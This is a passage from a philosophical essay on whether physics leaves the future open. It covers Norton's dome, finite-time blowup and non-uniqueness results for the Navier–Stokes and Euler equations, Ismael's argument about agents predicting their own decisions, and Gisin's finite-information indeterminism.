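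Suppose α is 12, in metres and seconds. The ball can stay at the top forever, with *r* = 0 and no acceleration. It can also stay there until some moment T and then move off according to *r* = (*t* − T)⁴. Its acceleration is then 12(*t* − T)², which is 12 times the square root of *r*, as the law requires. Half a second after T it has moved about six centimetres. Nothing pushes it off, and the law also holds at T, when the force and the acceleration are both zero. T can be any moment, and the ball can leave in any direction.

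The usual guarantee that such equations have a single solution requires that the force not change too abruptly from place to place. It does not apply here, because √*r* rises infinitely steeply at *r* = 0. More data would not help a forecaster, who already knows that the ball's position and speed are both exactly 0. Newton's law also gives no probability that the ball will leave within the next minute.

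The dome helps show what an equation allows, but it is poor evidence about what any ball does. Its curvature is infinite at the top, so nobody could build one out of atoms, and a ball placed even slightly off the top has only one possible path. Newton's theory may also never have been meant to cover such a surface.

Even a real dome of this kind would not be enough to make the future open. Suppose the ball leaves the top at 12:03. A believer in the block universe can accept that the state at noon and the laws do not fix when the ball leaves, and still say that it leaves at 12:03 and that this is a fact about 12:03. To conclude that the matter was unsettled at noon, we also need premise 2.

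Mulder and Dieks discuss a case where determinism fails although every particle obeys deterministic laws. In a spacetime made by cutting two slits and rejoining their edges, time loops in one region, and a particle at rest there goes round forever. The particle never crosses the slice of time before the region begins, so the complete state on that slice is compatible with any number of such particles. They compare this to the missing data of statistical physics, since the particles exist but the earlier slice contains no information about them. Jenann Ismael would not find openness here either, because she ties it to decisions that an agent has yet to make.

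### When smooth fluid motion breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes under pressure, friction and any outside force, and the Euler equations leave out friction. A solution is smooth if the velocity and all its rates of change are finite and vary continuously. In 1934 the mathematician Jean Leray left open whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. In 2026 mathematicians and AI systems proved that such a flow can stop being smooth.

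OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* concerns a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force. Its top speed grows without limit within a finite time, although its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The fluid spirals into a shrinking core. Whenever the time left before blowup falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times narrower and the flow in it slightly more than ten times faster. The core's energy still falls towards zero because the core contains less and less fluid. No smooth solution with bounded energy continues through the moment of blowup.

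In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, the velocity's gradient, which measures how sharply the velocity changes from place to place, grows without limit even with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu also proved breakdown for the Euler equations without a force, and that Alpöge and Buckmaster did the same for Navier–Stokes. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, the Navier–Stokes result covers smooth starting flows both in open space and in a periodic box, where fluid that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side.

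*Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities. Smooth solutions might last forever, they might break down with the later flow still unique, or they might break down and leave several possible continuations. The proofs rule out only the first, so the equations may still determine what happens next.

Continuing the flow past the breakdown requires weak solutions, which satisfy the equations on average over small regions and may contain points of infinite speed. Leray proved that every starting flow with finite energy has at least one weak solution that lasts forever, and the result extends to flows under a smooth force. As long as a smooth solution exists, any weak solution of Leray's kind from the same start agrees with it. So the Navier–Stokes equations fix the flow up to the breakdown and allow at least one continuation afterwards.

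The Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow sometimes allow more than one future from the same starting state. Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo, in *Non-uniqueness of Leray solutions of the forced Navier-Stokes equations*, found two different flows that start from rest under the same force, though the force is singular at the start. *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025) gives a computer-assisted proof that infinitely many flows can begin from the same state even with no force acting on the fluid.

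Hou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Viscous Cascade Construction of Nonunique Leray–Hopf Solutions*, found a continuum of solutions that share a starting flow, without relying on a computer. The starting flow is smooth except at one point, around which they nest infinitely many swirls, each smaller and faster than the last. A slight disturbance in one swirl grows and disturbs the next larger one. If the chain starts from a smaller swirl, a smaller initial disturbance is enough to produce a visible difference at the same later time. In the limit there is no initial difference at all, and the flows still diverge with nothing to set off the divergence, as with the ball on the dome.

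But Hou and colleagues constructed their starting flow directly rather than by letting a smooth flow break down. Their result therefore does not show whether the flows in the 2026 breakdown proofs have several continuations, and neither does a proof that smoothness fails.

For the Euler equations, non-uniqueness is weaker evidence that the future is unsettled, because the definition of a weak solution is so permissive. In its account of earlier work, OpenAI mentions weak Euler flows, with no outside force, whose kinetic energy follows any prescribed smooth positive curve. Nobody thinks a real fluid could gain energy in this way, so these flows are a reason to require a stricter definition of a solution before drawing conclusions about the future.

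The breakdown also doesn't mean that there is no fact about what real water would do. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, and in OpenAI's flow the core is roughly √(ντ) wide, where ν is the viscosity and τ is the time remaining before the breakdown. For water, ν is about one millionth of a square metre per second. If the constants in the construction are near one, the core would be as narrow as a water molecule about a ten-trillionth of a second before the breakdown. By then the equations would no longer describe water, but its molecules would still be moving.

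## Whether an agent's own future is there to be known

Most defenders of an open future rely on a theory of time and on laws that leave more than one outcome possible. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael argues that a person's future is open to that person even if the laws are deterministic and all of history forms a single four-dimensional whole. She starts from the feature of time that the physicist Roger Penrose found hardest to explain, the feeling that "potentialities seem to be transformed into actualities". People looking across a valley assume that the far hillside was there before it came into view, but most think of next week as coming into being while they live through it.

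One explanation for why the future seems open is that we know much less about it than about the past. Penrose rejected this because we feel that we can *affect* the future, and finding something hard to guess doesn't give anyone power over it. Ismael agrees with him. She starts from a limit on what people can predict about themselves, but denies that the resulting openness is merely epistemic. If she is right, it may be possible after all to draw sound conclusions about how the world is from what a knower cannot do.

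### Ignorance, disturbance and interference

Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, uses examples to distinguish three obstacles to representing a fact correctly. The first is ignorance. If a wall blocks your view of a garden, you don't know what is behind it, but what is there doesn't depend on what you believe. The second is disturbance. If you let some air out of a tyre while fitting a pressure gauge, the gauge shows a different pressure from the definite one the tyre had before. The third is interference, in which the fact depends on the act of representing it. Her first example is a computer that has to say whether the answer it is about to display is "no".

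| Question put to the computer | If it displays "yes" | If it displays "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer you are about to display "no"? | The answer is false | The answer is false |
| Is the answer you are about to display "yes"? | The answer is true | The answer is true |

The question in the top row produces negative interference, so the computer cannot give a true answer. The other question produces positive interference, so any answer makes itself true. The switch that falsifies predictions is a case of negative interference. If we rewired it to move to whatever position the forecaster typed, the interference would be positive and no forecaster could be wrong.

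Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions both occur in ordinary life. An influential analyst predicts that a share price will rise, and the prediction makes people buy, which pushes the price up. A man is so afraid of losing a lover who is wary of commitment that his fear drives her away. Scriven's election forecast is self-defeating, because voters react to it in ways that make it false.

The computer cannot correctly answer the question of which word will appear on a screen, but the question itself is sound, since any other computer could answer it correctly, and so could the same computer at any other time. A programmer might try to remove the difficulty by ruling that statements about that word are neither true nor false. Ismael points out that the ruling would be hard to limit to those statements. A camera may record the screen, and somebody may read the word and tell a friend,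 so the programmer would have to say the same about statements describing the recording and the conversation. This is a reason to doubt that interference removes facts.

### The detective and the patient

Ismael compares two people who keep changing their minds. A detective first thinks that a murder was a robbery gone wrong, then suspects the husband, and then the butler. A patient goes back and forth between taking medicine for the rest of her life and having a risky operation that might cure her. The detective's opinions don't affect who committed the crime, but the patient's thoughts determine whether she has the operation.

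The patient could try to predict her own choice as an observer would. Suppose 80 per cent of people with her history choose the medicine. An observer who knows only this should put the chance of an operation at 20 per cent. But an observer who learns that she has decided to have the operation should ignore the statistic, because her history affects the outcome mainly through her decision. Statisticians say that the decision screens off the history. The 20 per cent is of little use to the patient because she makes the decision herself, and concluding "I will decide to have the operation" can be the decision itself. Deciding to have the operation does not guarantee that she will, since she may lose her nerve at the hospital, just as people decide to give up gambling and then go on gambling.

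A chess program faces the same situation. It can calculate how a game between two other programs will go, even if one is an exact copy of itself. When it tries to calculate its own game, it reaches a move that depends on what it decides, and it has to choose. In *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, the physicist Rovelli says that the future is literally open for such a program even if the program is strictly deterministic, because it contains a set of possible continuations and its choice among them helps determine which one happens. He also thinks the paradoxical question about "no" is unnecessary. Programming a computer to answer it truthfully means telling it to print "no" if it prints "yes" and "yes" if it prints "no", and one can dismiss those instructions as contradictory. He puts the emphasis instead on knowledge being a physical thing that affects what happens next, and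 Ismael accepts this correction.

The idea of interference doesn't itself distinguish the future from the past, so she turns to records to explain the difference. Physicists think that the universe was once in a state of very low entropy, which roughly means it was highly ordered. Together with the laws, this explains why the present contains traces of the past, such as footprints and scars, but nothing comparable for the future. If the murder left even a faint trace, then given that trace, nothing the detective does now changes the probability that the butler did it. The patient's operation next week has no trace to protect it from interference in this way.

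### How the argument goes

Put as a series of steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Representing the world is a physical act, so an agent's thoughts and predictions are themselves events in the world.
2. Some other events depend on these acts, because what people think affects what they do.
3. So no complete picture of the world is fixed independently of an embedded agent's thoughts.
4. If the agent's future were open only in a merely epistemic sense, there would be such a picture, and she would just not have seen all of it yet.
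5. So the openness of her future is not merely epistemic.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny. Step 3 follows if it means that a complete picture would have been different had the agent thought differently. Step 4 is the problem. Someone who says that the patient merely doesn't know what she will do can accept that the answer depends on her thinking. He can say that a complete history of the world includes her sleepless night, the decision it led to and what happened at the hospital. That history would have been different if she had thought differently, but it is still complete and contains the answer she does not yet have.

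### What the past leaves undetermined

Ismael also uses relativity to argue against the merely epistemic reading. Suppose somebody tells the patient that the past and the laws already fix what she will do, and that she only lacks the information. That would be right in Newtonian physics with deterministic laws. But in relativity, only events in her past light cone could have influenced her by now, and these do not determine what comes next.

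Suppose that it is noon and that space is flat and unlimited. What happens to the patient at one o'clock can depend on anything that was within two light-hours of her at eleven, a light-hour being the distance light travels in an hour. But her past light cone at noon includes only what was within one light-hour of her at eleven. Going further back doesn't close the gap. A thousand hours before noon, the relevant region extends 1,001 light-hours from her, and her past light cone covers only 1,000. There is always an outer shell from which something could arrive between noon and one. So even if she knew the position and motion of every particle in her past light cone, many different futures would still be possible for her. Her rough knowledge of the world is therefore not the only reason she has several possible futures.

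A complete slice of time does fix what the patient will do, and she may one day be in a position to see this. At the end of her life, her past light cone contains enough of the world as it was long before her birth to imply everything she ever did. Ismael denies that the patient's choice was therefore already determined while she lay awake, because some of the determining events were not in the patient's past that night. She made the same point about the distant pulse of light. Ismael admits that something puzzling remains, since the choice looks open beforehand but in retrospect looks as if it could not have gone any other way.

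In *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023) accept the physics and illustrate it with a 1966 Larry Niven story in which the core of the galaxy has exploded and the radiation is travelling towards Earth as fast as any news of it could. They doubt that the limit explains why the future *feels* open, because people have never been able to collect and process even the data in their past light cones, and that practical inability would be enough to produce the feeling. Ismael replies that she brought in relativity only to block one argument for the merely epistemic reading, namely that the past fixes the future whether or not we know it.

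Even in that role, relativity helps her only in some universes. Rovelli points out that the puzzle returns inside a box with perfectly isolating walls, or in a suitably closed universe. Suppose the patient lives in such a box, one light-second across. Everything that was in the box a second before noon is in her past light cone at noon, and nothing can get in from outside. If the laws are deterministic, her past does fix her future. Yet she would lie awake just as before, and any forecast that reached her would still feed into her decision. So this interference, rather than the light cone, makes her future open, in whatever sense it is open in the box. In the box, "already" also has a plain meaning, and her choice already has only one possible result.

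The light-cone argument also cannot show that a fact is missing. Its conclusion is only that one region of spacetime does not determine what happens in another. For example, the events in your past light cone don't strictly determine whether a meteorite is hitting the Moon right now, since light from the Moon takes more than a second to reach you. That gives you no reason to doubt that the Moon is in a particular state.

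### Spectators and friends

Price, in *The practical arrow*, doubts that interference is enough to make anyone's future feel open. He adapts Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*, imagining angels who each sit on the shoulder of one Berliner and try to predict what that person will do. The angels want nothing and decide nothing. But if an angel's presence unsettles some people in ways the angel cannot foresee, some of the predictions will undermine themselves. This is interference, although the angels are still only spectators. Price then imagines a mind that is related to its own body as an angel is to its Berliner, gathering information about itself but never using it. Such a mind would meet with interference but would have no sense of controlling what came next.

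Ismael largely agrees, but she prefers to build agency up in stages, beginning with a minimal kind that even a rock has, because some events are things the rock does. Deliberation comes much later, when a creature can predict the effects of its possible actions and use them for its own ends. She finds the angels useful mainly as a contrast with us, because our thoughts move our bodies and we cannot leave those thoughts out when we describe the world.

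The case of the angels also tests whether a fact that depends on being represented can still be a fact. What a Berliner does next depends partly on what his angel predicts, but the angel doesn't decide what he does. It has to wait and see, and if its prediction was wrong, it was wrong about something the Berliner really did. So an outcome can depend on a prediction and still be something for the predictor to find out.

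Price also thinks that the account leaves out why we cannot affect the past. A craving for doughnuts may be a sign that someone grew up in Berlin, but nobody can acquire a Berlin childhood by choosing a doughnut. He thinks the link fails because deliberation comes before the choice and replaces its usual cause, so the explanation has to mention that agents deliberate before they act. Ismael replies that this order is itself a product of physics, since creatures that deliberate evolved to exploit records. Both agree that the detective's present choices cannot alter who committed the murder.

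Braddon-Mitchell and Miller give an example that is harder for her. Pippa works in Michigan and is considering a job in Hong Kong. She collects a great deal of information and deliberates. Her friend Janet privately thinks the effort is pointless because Pippa is bound to stay. During a tea break, Pippa has the same thought about herself. Then she returns to deliberating and decides to stay. She and Janet were both right, and for the same reasons. It seems that one process in Pippa's mind can predict what another will decide, provided the prediction does not influence the decision. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller say this leaves only the observation that a process of deliberation cannot predict its own result except by reaching it.

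Ismael grants that a bystander who doesn't interfere may predict a decision, just as her husband can tell what she will order in a restaurant. But she can respond to any prediction she hears. She takes the need to keep predictions secret from her as a sign that her choice settles whether they are right, and not the other way round.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Janet's success deprives Pippa of her choice, but it does not support the claim that there was no fact about what Pippa would do. If Pippa's staying makes Janet right, then it has to be part of the world's history. Janet can therefore be right about Pippa's future, although Pippa cannot discover it by deliberating without also bringing it about. Whether a fact is there to be known can vary from one person to another, but whether it obtains does not. Someone could still insist that Janet's prediction was not yet true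 when she made it, but he would need a theory of time to support this, because interference does not show it.

### The charge of a slide

The philosopher Zijian Zhu raised the objection that bears most directly on unknowable facts. Ismael quotes him as accusing her of sliding without justification from "instability of representations to representations of instability". He asks why he can't hold contrary views at different times about the same fixed piece of reality. The detective does that, and Zhu thinks nothing shows that the patient's case is different.

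She answers that there was no slide, because in the patient's case one cannot separate the representation from the thing represented. The patient's thoughts are part of the world and affect her body, so they help produce the event she is thinking about. Zhu can have contrary views about any piece of reality, but he can't treat it as fixed independently of his views when it varies with them.

Zhu also worries that if unstable representations implied unstable facts, the past would be unstable too. Traces can be destroyed and new ones can be found, so what counts as fixed might change over time. Ismael replies that a trace is available, in her sense, if some physically possible process could recover it, whether or not anyone has the instruments or the theory to do so. Burning a letter therefore does not make the past less fixed, as long as the smoke and ash still carry some information about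 what the letter said. Her answer covers only events that leave a trace, but she offers traces as one thing that protects the past from interference and does not say that an event without them would be open.

Her reply to the main charge is right that the patient's future varies with what the patient thinks, whereas the murder the detective is investigating doesn't vary with what he thinks. But "not fixed independently of what she thinks" is weaker than "not fixed", and Zhu asked about the second. On that point, she replies that calling all events fixed seems to her to add nothing to the truism that whatever happens, happens. The tenseless sense of "obtains" requires only that. If the patient has the operation on Tuesday, then her having it on Tuesday obtains, whatever she was thinking on Monday night.

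### What the argument denies

At the end of her reply, Ismael says that the instability she has described does not threaten objectivity or realism, adding, "The objective facts are the objective facts." Her position becomes clearer if we consider which statements about the patient's operation it allows while the patient is still undecided.

| Statement | Her position |
|---|---|
| A complete slice of time, together with deterministic laws, implies whether the patient will have the operation | Accepts |
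| The events in the patient's past light cone, together with the laws, imply whether she will have it | Rejects |
| A bystander who keeps quiet might predict whether she will have it | Accepts |
| Whether she will have it is independent of what she thinks | Rejects |
| It is already fixed, and she has only to find out | Rejects |
| There is an objective fact about what happens | Accepts |

Nothing Ismael rejects conflicts with the last line. An event's dependence on another event is no reason to think it fails to obtain. A lamp that is on because Ann pressed the switch is still on. Ismael's own examples of how thought shapes the physical world include refrigerators, roads and buildings, which exist even though they would not if people had never thought of them. Likewise, if the computer's display of "no" depends on its answering "no", a "no" still appears on the screen, and the camera records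 it.

The refrigerator exists now, while the patient's operation has yet to take place, but interference doesn't explain why that difference should matter. Before Ann reaches the switch, whether the lamp will be on at noon also depends on something she hasn't done. Anyone who denies that there is already a fact about noon does so because of a view about time, which would apply equally to an eclipse that no decision can affect.

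Some of her sentences seem to deny more. She writes that for an agent "there is no well-defined conception of the Universe as a whole" independent of what the agent does, that there is no mind-independent world insofar as the world includes minds, and that the universe is incomplete for us. She also compares the agent to someone who reaches for an object floating in water and pushes it away by reaching. The comparison conveys why the patient can't know her own decision before she makes it, but the object is somewhere in the water the whole time.

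Rovelli gives a reason to take the incompleteness seriously. He grants that an outside observer with enough data could in principle describe the patient's deliberation as an ordinary physical process, with a future no more open than its past. But he points out that any such observer is also a physical thing, and that the observer's description leaves the observer out. This is true, and it resembles the theorems of Wolpert and Breuer, in which every device or observer inside the world misses something. However, each account misses something different. The observer's account omits the observer but includes the patient, while the patient's account omits what she has yet to decide and may well include the observer. The gaps in these accounts are no evidence of a gap in what they describe.

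Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn (2023), in *Stepping down from mere appearance*, support her with a model of a simple learning machine driven by heat flowing from a hot region to a cold one. The machine has parts that act on its surroundings, sensors that respond to them, and a unit that simulates what the sensors should register after each action. When the simulation doesn't match what the sensors register, the unit adjusts itself, and over time the machine wastes less energy. It ends up with a model of its world centred on its own actions. They conclude that there can be no pure conception of the world independent of ourselves, only the knowledge of agents engaged with it. The model illustrates why an agent's picture of the world will bear the marks of the agent. But the machine learns only because its simulation can differ from what its sensors register, so the model itself relies on a difference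 between what the machine predicts and what occurs.

Ismael warns against reading her view in "too thinly epistemic" a way. The philosopher Hoerl (2023), in *The Flow of time*, finds the "too thinly" revealing, because her account is still about what an agent can predict. He suggests that the ordinary idea of the future coming into being is instead that an agent can bring into existence things that do not yet exist, and that nobody can then undo this. On this idea, something about the operation itself would change when the patient decides. Ismael replies that the operation stays the same and that the change lies in the patient's point of view, since the patient sees it first as something to come, then while it happens and finally in memory. She does not make the claim Hoerl describes, which would give a reason to think that there is not yet a fact about the operation.

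The denial is still right that an agent cannot treat her own undecided future as something settled without her that she has only to look at. This is a substantial point about agents, but it does not require any fact to be missing, or any exception to the premise that a system's having a state does not consist in anyone's ability to know about it. Even a decision that depends on a forecast of that decision is not an exception. The operation consists in what a surgeon does to the patient's body, and her thoughts are among its causes. It therefore depends on her deciding, not on her being able to know in advance. That dependence is why she cannot look up the answer beforehand, and this inability ends when she makes up her mind.

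## Whether limits on information are limits on what there is

Most physicists assume that the starting number of the lamp that multiplies by ten has all its decimals. Nicolas Gisin thinks that in any real system the decimals stop somewhere, and that past that point there is not yet a fact about what the system will do.

### Digits that do not exist yet

Gisin (2018) begins his argument in *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* by claiming that a finite volume can hold only finitely many bits (0s or 1s), because each stored bit takes up some room, if only a few cubic nanometres. Work on black holes supports the same limit, since storing a bit takes energy, and too much energy in one place forms a black hole.

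An exact position seems to need more than that. Some numbers with endless digits, such as ⅓ and π, carry little information because a short program can print them. But programs, like Rescher's statements, fit into a single list and the numbers between 0 and 1 do not, so for almost all of those numbers, no program can print the digits. Gisin borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, a list of every possible string of letters in which each string is followed by 00 if it is not a yes/no question, 01 if it is a question whose answer is yes, and 10 if the answer is no. These codes, read in order as the digits of one number, contain the answer to every yes/no question that can be put into words. If a marble's position were an exact number, it could be this one.

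The argument then goes roughly as follows.

1. A finite region contains only finite information.
2. The exact position of a marble in that region would almost certainly contain infinite information.
3. So the marble has no exact position.
4. In a chaotic system, later states depend on later and later digits of the present state.
5. So the present does not fix some later states, even if the equations of motion are the usual ones.

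Gisin illustrates line 4 with a binary counterpart of the rule that multiplied by ten. It doubles the number and drops the whole part, so each step removes the first binary digit. Suppose a lamp is on whenever the number is ½ or more, meaning its first binary digit is 1. Suppose also that the starting number has only six definite digits, with question marks for the rest.

| Step | Number in binary | Lamp |
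|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101101??… | On |
| 1 | 0.01101??… | Off |
| 2 | 0.1101??… | On |
| 3 | 0.101??… | On |
| 4 | 0.01??… | Off |
| 5 | 0.1??… | On |
| 6 | 0.??… | Depends on the seventh digit |

On the usual view, the question marks stand for digits that exist but that nobody knows, so there is a fact from the start about whether the lamp will be on at step 6. On Gisin's view, the seventh digit has no value at the start, so even a forecaster who knew every fact at step 0 could only guess whether the lamp would be on. The digit acquires a value at random before step 6, and at that step the lamp is either on or off.

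Systems such as pendulums and a single planet circling its sun are unaffected, because forecasting them to ten digits requires only about ten digits of the starting state. *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026), which Gisin's collaborator Flavio Del Santo co-wrote, says that classical determinism requires two assumptions, that the equations have one solution for each starting state and that starting states are infinitely precise. Norton's dome violates the first assumption, and Gisin and Del Santo deny the second.

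### What could replace exact numbers

A world with finite information can still be deterministic. A finite Game of Life grid, for example, holds one bit per cell, and each pattern fixes the next. Whether a physics without exact numbers is deterministic therefore depends largely on what replaces them. Del Santo and Gisin compare four candidates in *Physics without Determinism* (2019).

| Replacement | Trouble they find with it |
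|---|---|
| Numbers that stop after a fixed count of digits | The count would be a new constant of nature, and it would depend on the units |
| Fractions | All the digits are still fixed in advance, and no square with sides of length 1 could exist, since its diagonal is √2 |
| Numbers that a program can print, with random ones in place of the rest | Removing the awkward numbers by hand looks arbitrary |
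| Lists of tendencies | Nobody can say how or when a tendency turns into a digit |

They choose the lists, which they call finite-information quantities. Each binary digit has a propensity, an objective tendency *q* to come out as 1. A definite digit has *q* equal to 0 or 1, and a wholly open one has *q* = ½. The information in a digit is 1 − H(*q*), where H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*). Suppose the lamp's starting number has its six definite digits, then a seventh with *q* = 0.9, an eighth with *q* = 0.3 and ½ for all the others. The six definite digits contribute six bits, the seventh 0.53, the eighth 0.12 and the rest nothing, so the endless list contains about 6.65 bits. The lamp then has a present tendency of 90 per cent to be on at step 6, and its state at step 8 is completely open.

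The lack of an explanation for how digits become definite is a serious problem, which Del Santo and Gisin call the "classical measurement problem". Digits cannot become definite at one universal rate, because a different rule for how a system evolves might use a thousand digits at every step. Perhaps measurement makes digits definite, but this proposal needs a definition of measurement, and that definition has to allow for things having temperatures long before there were thermometers.

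Seven years later, the gap was still there. Gisin (2026), in *From Quantum Cryptography to Intuitionism and beyond*, holds that the temperature in Geneva exactly ten years from now has no value at present, and says that he does not know when it will get one. He has meanwhile borrowed a mathematics for such quantities from Brouwer, whose numbers grow with time instead of arriving complete. The computer scientist Gilles Brassard pointed out a flaw in the simple picture of digits appearing one by one. New information can alter old digits, since a quantity that stands at 0.4999 may become 0.5000 when a little more arrives. (Alan Turing had made the same mistake.)

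Brouwer tied mathematics to the mind, but Gisin doesn't want to tie physics to it. He calls himself a realist who thinks things exist independently of any observer, so *Naturalistic intuitionism for physics* (2025) treats the randomness of the later digits as a feature of the world. Gisin argues that the seventh digit is missing because there is nowhere for it to exist, not because we can't find it out.

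### A past that runs out of room

Del Santo and Gisin (2022), in *The open past in an indeterministic physics*, accept that if the world can hold only limited information about the future, the same is true of the past. Their model universe can store at most N bits, roughly half about the past and half about the future. A past event that either happened or didn't takes one bit, whereas a possible future event takes several, because the record must include its propensity, a fraction such as 0.37. If N is 1,000, the 500 or so bits for the past therefore extend further from the present than the 500 or so for the future. This is meant to explain why we know more about yesterday than about tomorrow.

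As time passes, the model erases its oldest entries to make room for new events. Once it has erased the information about which of *n* events took place, it gives each of them the same weight, 1/*n*. If Caesar's breakfast is beyond the limit, there is no longer a fact about what he ate. A statement about an erased past stays indeterminate forever, unlike one about next year, which will become true or false when next year comes.

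Del Santo and Gisin say that the model does not claim to describe how nature erases anything. It assumes a fixed budget without support, and it also assumes that if nothing now records what Caesar ate, there is no fact about what he ate. Łukasiewicz willingly accepted that inference. Dummett's link between truth and evidence leads to the same conclusion, but he thought it undesirable. The model also implies that Caesar's eating bread was once definite, with a propensity of 1, even though the present no longer determines it. That past definiteness is enough for his eating bread that morning to obtain in the tenseless sense.

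### Storing a value and having one

Line 1 of Gisin's argument may mean that nobody can store and retrieve more than a certain number of bits in a region, or that things in the region cannot be in more than a certain number of different states. Facts about memory chips support the first claim. To store a bit, an engineer needs two states that an instrument can reliably tell apart, so the number of bits that fit in a box depends on what instruments can distinguish. A marble doesn't store its position that way. It is simply somewhere, and being in a place that is hard to describe takes no extra energy.

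*Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?* (2020), a reply to Del Santo and Gisin, distinguishes a thing from its representation. By this distinction, the infinite string of digits belongs to the representation. A rod of length π in centimetres has length 1 if we use the rod itself as the unit, and changing the unit does not change the rod. The ratio between the rod and the old centimetre still has endless digits, so the problem remains, but it is less obvious that the rod contains an infinite amount of anything.

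The limit from black holes comes closer to the second claim. But it belongs to a physics in which quantum theory already governs small scales, and Gisin concedes that a search for the point where the digits of classical quantities stop would run into quantum physics first. If his conclusion rests on the black hole limit, it is no longer about classical physics.

A limit on how much information can be stored implies a limit on what exists only with a further premise, which Gisin has stated. In a passage from 2012 that he and Del Santo repeat, he considers the view that every quantity always has a value. He writes that either measurements can reveal the value or it is inaccessible, "hence unphysical". This step from inaccessible to unphysical plays the role that the knowability principle played in the argument about the lamp, with physical records in place of knowers. Its advantages are that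 it doesn't mention minds and that it lets a coin beyond our horizon show heads as long as the coin affects something there. The premise still needs support, and the toy agents who could not learn an object's position and momentum together show that one can coherently suppose it false.

### Questions without answers

Müller (2020), in *Undecidability and unpredictability*, reaches a similar conclusion without counting bits. He starts with geometry, where mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to prove from Euclid's other axioms that a line has exactly one parallel through any point outside it. In the nineteenth century they learned that the other axioms don't settle the number of parallels, since there are consistent geometries with one, with many and with none. According to Müller, the other axioms describe a more general structure, for which the question of how many parallels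 there are has no answer. He calls the structure *undifferentiated* in that respect, like a stem cell that has not yet become a particular type of cell.

He reads Gödel's theorem the same way. If a theory can neither prove nor disprove a sentence *A*, the structure the theory describes can be completed with *A* true or with *A* false. "Either *A* or not-*A*" is still true, because it holds in every completion, just as "on or off" held on every branch of Thomason's tree.

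Müller grants that Gödel's results don't apply directly to the physical world, but he extends the idea by analogy. Physicists used to ask about the properties of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and whether two distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense. They later concluded that neither question had an answer. Müller suspects the same is true of the question of what exact configuration the world is in at a given moment. Nothing would then be hidden from us, and he concludes, "We can know what there is to know."

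The geometrical case is convincing because the shorter list of axioms does not have to describe a single space, but halting is different. Suppose a program never halts and a certain theory cannot prove this. Müller is right that the theory then has a completion in which the program halts. But in that completion it halts only after a number of steps greater than every ordinary whole number. No machine running step by step ever reaches such a point, so whether the program halts is settled even though the theory leaves it open. Müller could answer that no list of axioms a computer could generate describes the ordinary whole numbers and nothing else. That is true, but it limits only what such lists can describe.

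His examples from physics are better, and they rely on more than undecidability. Physicists gave up the ether, absolute rest and absolute simultaneity because they could account for the observations without them. If he means his closing declaration literally, it is the knowability principle again, and Fitch's proof applies to it.

### The currently unknowable

In *A Strict Epistemic Approach to Physics*, the physicist Per Östborn (2017) identifies the state of the world with "potential knowledge", which is everything that all perceiving subjects together could in principle work out from what they perceive at a given moment. He distinguishes things that are currently unknowable, which somebody may learn later, from things that nobody could ever know, which he calls "not part of the world". He argues that if anything is currently unknowable, the world is not deterministic.

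1. Some quantity now has a value that lies outside potential knowledge.
2. That value can vary independently of everything inside potential knowledge.
3. Somebody may find out the value later.
4. Nobody could have deduced it from what was knowable now.
5. So the present does not determine the future.

Line 5 follows if "the present" means what is knowable at present. But by line 1, the quantity has a value now, and if the present includes that value, it may completely fix the later discovery. If a coin lies under a cup and nobody's perceptions give any clue to it, the world is indeterministic by Östborn's definition until somebody lifts the cup. He assumes that the world would evolve deterministically if knowledge were complete, and he attributes all apparent randomness to incomplete knowledge. *Born's rule from epistemic assumptions* (2024) keeps the definition and explicitly states that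 potential knowledge is incomplete at all times. Laplace could have accepted most of this as a description of our ignorance.

Östborn argues that theories containing undetectable distinctions make wrong predictions. Suppose two photons can each be in either of two equally available states. If swapping them produced a new arrangement, there would be four equally likely arrangements. The photons would be in different states in two of them, so the chance of finding them in different states would be ½. Physicists get the right answers by counting three arrangements, which makes the chance ⅓. This is good evidence that there is no fact about which photon is which.

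The evidence for Östborn's rule supports it only because the extra distinction changes the prediction. According to Del Santo and Gisin, the extra digits in classical physics change no predictions. If they are right, the digits are a counterexample to Östborn's rule, and nobody can use the rule to reject them.

### Models that no observation separates

The point extends beyond the digits. Suppose somebody watches the doubling lamp and writes down only whether it is on or off at each step. If the starting number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the record has exactly the same statistics as a series of fair coin tosses. The philosopher Patrick Suppes used the same doubling rule to distinguish determinism from predictability. He also argued, in *The Transcendental Character of Determinism* (1993), that for systems like this we cannot use the data to decide between a deterministic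 model and a random one.

Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, calls two models observationally equivalent if they have the same possible observations and give every sequence of them the same probability. A deterministic system can look random because an instrument may give the same reading for states that have different futures. Werndl proves that every random process in a broad class has an observationally equivalent deterministic system. An easy way to build one is to define its state as the complete list of outcomes, past and future, with a pointer that moves along the list over time. Each state then fixes the next, and the outcomes under the pointer have the same statistics as the random process. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2013) extends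 the results to systems that evolve in continuous time.

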